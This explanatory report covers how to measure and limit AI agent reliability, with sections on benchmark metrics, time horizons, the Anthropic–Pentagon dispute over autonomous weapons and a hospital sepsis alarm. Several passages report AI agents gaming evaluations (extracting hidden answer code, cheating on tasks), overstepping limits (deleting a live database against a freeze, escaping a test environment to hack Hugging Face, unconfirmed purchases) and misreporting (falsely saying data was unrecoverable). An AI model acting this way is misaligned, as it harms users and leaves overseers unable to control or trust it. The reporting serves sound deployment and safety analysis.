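| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | A language model read the record of each run and graded the violations |

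The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction and made the tools fail at random 20% of the time.

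The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent scores 0.99 if it commits a low-severity violation in 4 of 100 tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25) or a high-severity violation in 1 of 100 (1 − 0.01 × 1). A company that could accept four mishandled refunds but not one leaked customer file needs the frequency and the severity separately, and the paper reports both.

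### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

The formula for consistent outcomes is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task, and the sum covers all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if it solves it half the time.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its consistency is 1 on every task, and therefore 1 overall. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time, so its consistency on every task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

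| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |

Agent A is easier to match to suitable tasks. Once the deployer knows which tasks it fails, a person can do those and the agent can do the rest alone. Agent B could fail at any task, so no group of tasks is safe to hand over to it.

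But repetition can reduce B's failures. If the company runs B five times on each request and acts on the majority answer, B is right 94% of the time, provided that its failures are independent and its answers are easy to compare. Agent A would stay at 80% however often it ran. A refund agent could decide on each request five times and carry out only the majority decision, which takes about five times as much computing but issues no extra refunds. A low consistency score therefore matters more when actions take effect immediately than when the company can compare answers before acting.

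An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1, so the consistency score means little without the success rate. Testing an agent only five times also makes it look more consistent than it is. Random variation in the measured p adds 4p(1 − p)/5 to the expected score for each task, so in a five-run test agent B would score about 0.49 on average, and an agent that tossed a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.

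Real agents fall between A and B. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes an agent built on OpenAI's older GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and solved the rest only on some runs. If it solved the rest half the time, its consistency score would be about 0.67.

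### What the tests found

Success rates rose much faster than reliability over the two years of model releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Consistency remained low. Models often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, even with their adjustable randomness set to zero where possible. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

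Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, yet some did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. This matters for customer service, where one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". A company that tests an agent only with its own staff's phrasing may overestimate how well the agent will work with the public.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated. Discrimination, which determines whether confidence scores can be used to pick out the cases to refer, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The same model might therefore be able to refer doubtful cases when it changes airline bookings, but not when it researches a question on the web.

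Newer models also broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. For a company that wants to automate refunds, the frequency of these errors matters more than the overall success rate.

### Limits of the study

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are too few to rule out rare disasters. If an agent committed no serious violations on any of them, its true rate of serious violations on similar tasks could still be about 11%. Running each task five times does not provide 130 independent tests. The language model that graded violations can make mistakes, and the study covers accidents but not deliberate attacks.

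For each benchmark, the team also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold could change the results. A buyer should therefore test the whole product, since a vendor's agent may behave differently from another built on the same model.

Faulty tests can also distort a reliability profile. Models looked less well calibrated on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 sound ones. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, it counts as overconfident.

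The newest models in the paper include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their developers have all since released stronger models, so the paper is now more useful for learning how to measure reliability than for choosing a model.

One objection to the framework is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any dimension to suit the job. This is reasonable, but it means their overall reliability score, which weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, suits few jobs exactly.

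### Current models fail in different ways

Tests from late 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, show that leading models differ considerably in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant.

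OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. But it does badly on a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In November 2026 the firm reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for the model at its highest effort setting, which means that it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rivals' figures in the table come from the firm's October results, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

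| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | – |

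The 59% is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 18 of the other 30 and decline 12. A model that answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 38. This second model is better for an automatic reply that nobody checks, but the first is better if someone will check the answers.

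These tests show that a good result on one kind of error is weak evidence about another. A company's name is also a poor guide, given the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both made by Google. The tests are not enough to decide which model to buy, because the firm ran the models at different effort settings and 25 scenarios cannot represent every workplace.

A model's skill also varies by subject. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software firm that chose the overall leader would therefore have bought the model that scored lower on the firm's own kind of work.

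### Predicting success on an untested task

When testing every task is impossible, it would help to predict success from what a task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a method for this, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rate each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences it requires. For each scale, they then find the level at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that reaches level 4 in reasoning but only level 2 in scientific knowledge should do well on a logic puzzle and badly on an advanced chemistry question. A separate program uses all 18 ratings to estimate the probability of success on a task the model has not been tested on.

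Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reports that the method predicted the success or failure of two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with about 88% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of tasks that each model solves. The method also relies on benchmark questions that mostly ask for an answer, so it is less informative about agents that take actions.

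METR measures a task's difficulty only by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It has agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks, most with known human completion times, and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those probabilities of success. Many people misread these horizons as the time an agent can work unsupervised.

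Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By March 2026, the figure for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 80% horizon is much shorter, at about 1 hour 10 minutes for the leading model in early 2026.

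Even 80% is too low for most decisions that nobody reviews. The shape of METR's curve gives a rough idea of what stricter standards would mean. If t is the task length and H the 50% horizon, the odds of success are

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k,

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes imply that k is about 0.6. The agent would then reach 95% on tasks that take a person about 5 minutes, and 99% on tasks that take about 20 seconds. These last two figures are an illustration, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

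The newest models are even harder to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used until this autumn. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. In November, it released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that measurement is becoming more difficult.

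Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems, but above 30 minutes, extra length made tasks much harder. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

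Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic grading. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured its agents on its staff's work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI could reasonably let agents watch its training runs and alert staff to problems, but its engineers should expect to do most of the inference work themselves.

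*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with the benchmark trend. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares estimates for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. Staff may also ask for things that no agent could do, which would make agents look worse than they are. But even the smaller gaps are far too large for a deployer to use METR's horizons as a limit on what an agent may do alone.

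### A deleted database and the use of permissions

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite an order to freeze changes, a case that Rabanser and colleagues cite. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application, and included records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

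Lemkin had relied on an instruction, which works only if the agent follows it. A permission is a limit that the surrounding software enforces. If the agent's login cannot delete anything from the live database, a misread instruction cannot lead to deletions there. Deployers can set permissions according to whether they can undo each action.

| Action | Can the deployer undo it? | Suitable permission |
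| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Yes | The agent may act alone |
| Delete a customer record | Only with a backup | The software keeps deleted records for 30 days |
| Issue a refund | Sometimes | The agent may act alone up to a fixed amount per day |
| Send an email or publish a page | No, once people have read it | The agent writes a draft and a person sends it |

Permissions that reduce the loss from an error let an agent act alone at a higher error rate. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $50,000 if the data are lost permanently and $200 if someone can restore them. With the earlier figures of $20 for a referral and 0.5% for human error, the agent may act alone only if it errs in fewer than 0.54% of deletions when the data can't be restored, but in up to 10.5% when they can. A good backup may therefore do more than a better model to make an agent suitable for the task.

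Systems outside an agent have to enforce the limits on its actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites for people, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If the payment system had required the user's approval, the agent could not have skipped that step. But a person who has to approve 200 harmless actions a day will soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to reserve approvals for actions that are hard to undo.

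An agent's mistake is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. If the software keeps deleted records for 30 days, a record is lost when the customer complains on day 40. An agent that can read private files can leak them if it can also send messages, so the deployer has to consider permissions together.

Capable agents may also find ways around their limits. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. An ordinary office agent has far less reason to attempt this, and permissions still prevent simple accidents like the one at Replit. But the deployer should check that the agent cannot reach credentials with broader permissions, such as a password left in a file.

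### Whether better models will make matching unnecessary

Some people expect the problem to solve itself as models improve, and there has been real progress. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while its successor did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rate of rule violations on τ-bench has also fallen.

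Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent and could safely express complete confidence every time, but they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In their own tests, accuracy rose a great deal while consistency improved little, which supports their argument. The models they tested are no longer the best, so this pattern may have weakened.

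Newer evidence suggests that agents are still unevenly reliable. OpenAI's scope test covers one kind of misbehaviour, and a 0% result does not rule out rare failures unless the test had very many cases. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. It still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress may remain slower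 on work that calls for judgement.

When models improve, people also change how they use them. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 2% wrong, and a new model cuts the error rate to 0.2%. If the company then gives it 50,000 decisions a month, errors rise from 20 a month to 100, and some of the new decisions may be more serious than the old ones. No model can make up for missing information, such as the evidence of intent that Michigan's wage records lacked.

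More capable models need careful matching for fewer tasks. When an error costs $500 and someone can correct it, a strong model's error rate may already be far below the 4.5% limit, and a short trial would be enough to check. For costly or irreversible actions, the deployer still needs to test the model on the job itself, and to test again whenever it changes the model. For example, a company that replaced Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6.2 Astra in an unreviewed question-answering service would get a model that guesses far more often when it does not know the answer.

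## Autonomous weapons and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were too unreliable for the job. The Pentagon answered that the government decides how to use the tools it buys, and designated the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the designation, though neither had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets.

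### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits.

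In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) accepts partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He objects to weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though he thinks even these may one day be critical to national defence. He says frontier AI is "not reliable enough" to power them now, and that the Pentagon did not take up his offer of joint research on reliability.

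The two restrictions have different grounds. Amodei opposes mass domestic surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not change his mind. Better evidence and proper oversight could, however, remove his objection to autonomous weapons.

His claim covers frontier models such as Claude, not all weapons with autonomous functions. A missile that homes in on a radar signal runs on much narrower software. The statement also gives no error rate or standard that a model would have to meet. The claim is plausible because agents fail at tasks they have solved before, but nobody can derive a targeting error rate from tests on airline bookings.

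The restriction was only a promise in a contract. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the military used the model.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that authority over the armed forces belongs to the elected president, not to an unelected company. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department.

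Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a four-page memo that a vendor might disable or alter its model during the fighting if it disapproved of an operation. Michael later declared that Anthropic had told officials they would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception. The court found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations.

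A well-meant restriction can be hard to apply in combat. If an officer approves a list of 50 targets compiled by software and drones then attack them without further orders, lawyers could argue for days about whether a human selected the targets. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful uses.

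This is a good reason to hire another supplier. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract without calling the company a security risk.

### The supply-chain designation in court

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

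In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the law in her case covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, so by then the government no longer relied on the fear that the company could interfere during an operation. It still worried that a future version might arrive sabotaged. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say they were "very close" to a deal.

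A week after the ruling, Michael insisted that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, then ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk of the kind the act covers. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

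At the hearing in May, two judges worried that the model was unpredictable, and one called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gives much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Replacing Anthropic with a more compliant vendor may therefore solve a problem of trust, but the new model could be just as unpredictable.

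On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

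### Friendly aircraft and Patriot missiles in 2003

The courts did not need to examine how autonomous weapons perform in combat, but air defence offers some evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two men in a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. The Patriot also engaged two friendly targets, so 2 of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. Some accounts give 3 in 12 because they include an F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane.

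Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots shot down only roughly one in 20,500. But the Patriots had just nine enemy missiles to find among all those friendly flights. The Board reasoned that some 60 Patriot units had observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to kill someone.

A British military inquiry into the Tornado case found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, and the crew fired. They had about a minute to decide, lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture, and had learned to trust the system.

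Automation's share of the blame is disputed. The inquiry also listed faults in training, procedures and airspace control, and suspected but could not prove that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The Board criticised a largely automatic way of operating and recommended giving the crew more control. But a person had approved the shot at the Tornado, so adding an approval step would not have been enough without giving the crew more time or better information.

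### Why test results are less reliable in war

A driverless taxi meets much the same kinds of traffic every day, and other drivers rarely try to fool it, but an enemy looks for whatever makes a weapon fail and then does it repeatedly. Suppose software misidentifies 1% of vehicles in testing, and the enemy finds a paint pattern that fools it 90% of the time. If one vehicle in ten carries the pattern, the overall error rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%, even though the original test was accurate for the vehicles it included.

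Combat data are also scarce, and deception and the placement of sensors skew what there is, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error. Few programmes could run that many live trials, so most would have to be simulations, which include only the deceptions their designers thought of.

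Nobody can reverse a strike, and reviewing one beforehand may be impossible. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which is one reason armies want autonomy. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the department's rules on autonomous weapons made this argument in War on the Rocks. When the link is down, the weapon cannot refer a doubtful case to anyone, so it has to attack or hold fire. Holding fire can lose a battle, and attacking a misidentified target can kill civilians.

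Soldiers make terrible mistakes too, and a weapon that made fewer would save lives. A military would need the human error rate for the same task to show that its weapon makes fewer mistakes, and that rate is seldom available.

### The argument from missile defence

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that navies and armies have relied on automatic defences for decades. The Phalanx gun, for example, can track and shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each one.

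The case for autonomy here is strong, because people are too slow. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 67 seconds after the ship detects it 20 km away. If ten arrive together, a crew checking them one by one has less than seven seconds for each. Fast incoming missiles also look different from most other objects, and the weapon guards a small area for a limited time.

But the same reasoning favours shooting when in doubt. Let q be the chance that an approaching object is a missile that would kill all 300 people on a ship, and suppose that it is otherwise a friendly jet with two people aboard. Counting lives alone, the crew should fire if

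300q > 2(1 − q),

or if q is above about 0.7%. The ship might then shoot down as many as 150 friendly jets for each missile. A commander has to prevent this by other means, such as keeping friendly aircraft out of the area and making sure they can identify themselves.

Missile defence therefore justifies autonomy against a particular kind of object in a place that commanders control. It only weakly supports using an autonomous drone to search a city for enemy fighters. Such a drone has to distinguish between people who may look alike, and a short delay for human review may do much less harm than it would in missile defence.

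### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules already make this distinction. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive sets conditions for such weapons but does not ban them, though many people inside the department thought it did, according to War on the Rocks. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the department revised the directive in January 2023 and left the core unchanged.

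The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, hours and type of target, then launch a weapon that works alone within those limits.

The directive requires developers to show in testing that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Defences against missiles that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle do not need this approval if an operator supervises them and they do not target people.

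Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that no weapon had been required to go through the approval process by 2019, and that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The rules may also change. A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). That period had ended by October, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished a new version. Because the directive is policy and not law, a contract for "any lawful use" would allow whatever the next version permits.

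Tests also need people to design and check them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing independently of the programmes that build the weapons. His order was to cut its staff from 94 to 46, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so halving the independent office weakens the check on their results.

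### Limits on software that advises commanders

Much military AI recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. CSET's 2025 report on these decision-support systems advises commanders to examine three things before relying on a system.

| What to examine | Main concern | A limit that could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The setting may differ from the training data, and some questions have no knowable answer | Use the system to plan supply routes, but not to predict what the enemy will do |
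| Data | Data on combat are scarce, and the enemy may have planted some of them | Do not act on a target that only one type of sensor has detected |
| Human-machine interaction | Operators may accept confident but wrong answers, especially under stress | Let only qualified operators use the system for lethal operations |

The limits in the last column are illustrations, except for the operator qualifications, which CSET recommends. CSET also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a missile will land from its speed and direction, but it has no similar law for calculating whether a general will retreat. This helps explain why missile defence suits automation better than most military decisions do.

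CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which their forces may use a system, much as an operational design domain does for a driverless car. It also recommends regular recertification of units, a responsible AI officer in each, and records of errors. The advice is sensible and fairly cheap, but a unit in danger may not follow it. The AI officer would presumably answer to the commander who wants to use the system, so serious incidents should also be reported to someone outside the unit.

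### Who should judge whether a weapon is reliable

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from this knowledge, not from a wish to second-guess its military expertise. His warning could cost Anthropic $200 million, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the company also has a public reputation for caution to protect, and it can't see how its model performs on classified missions.

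The Pentagon can test the model on those missions and knows how a delay would harm its troops. But it also benefits from getting a weapon quickly, while civilians near the target bear much of the risk. Neither side has published test results that would settle the question.

The law of war forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a sufficiently unreliable weapon is illegal. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so a legal weapon is not necessarily reliable enough for a particular task. A weapon could be lawful in an empty desert and still make too many mistakes in a town.

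I think the vendor should disclose what it has tested and which failures it found, and independent government testers should then test the weapon for the particular mission. The Pentagon could authorise that mission only if the results met a standard it had set in advance, and Congress could see the results. A vendor should remain free to refuse the sale, but refusing protects nobody for long if a competitor will supply an equally unreliable model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other vendors had never raised its concerns.

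### The decision in Geneva

A government that tests its weapons badly puts people in other countries at risk, which is one argument for international rules. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting an agreement on autonomous weapons. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), their talks will continue until 2028.

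Most states at the Geneva talks wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia objected, and because the convention works by consensus, the parties settled for an instrument that may not create any legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing The Guardian. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a treaty within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject three weeks earlier.

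The drafters could start from a 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and it would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation of use. Most missile defences could meet those conditions. But any party, including Russia, can still block the final text, and a non-binding agreement would depend on each military to enforce the limits on itself.

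## A hospital sepsis alarm and what buyers can require

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm built into Epic Systems' medical-record software. They had less evidence to judge it by than a defence ministry, which can order its own tests of a weapon before buying it. Epic had developed and validated the model itself, on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. When researchers tested the model at a hospital outside those health systems, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

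Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and its early symptoms are vague, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). An alarm that gave staff a few hours' notice could save many lives. Epic's sepsis model uses each patient's record to compute a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do.

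No regulator had checked the model's accuracy. The first AI tool that the FDA authorised for identifying sepsis was a different product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes. IDx-DR, by contrast, had to meet accuracy targets that its researchers had agreed with the FDA in advance.

### One hospital's check of the vendor's figures

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

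Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At a threshold of 6, the results were as follows.

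| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because staff were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays, or 1 in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

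Epic replied that each health system must set its own threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms. That is true, but the alarm caught only 33% of cases while already going off in 18% of all stays, and catching more would have required a lower threshold and even more alerts.

### Alerts that came after the doctors had acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined whether the alerts came early enough to help. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020 and calculated the model's results three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

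| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

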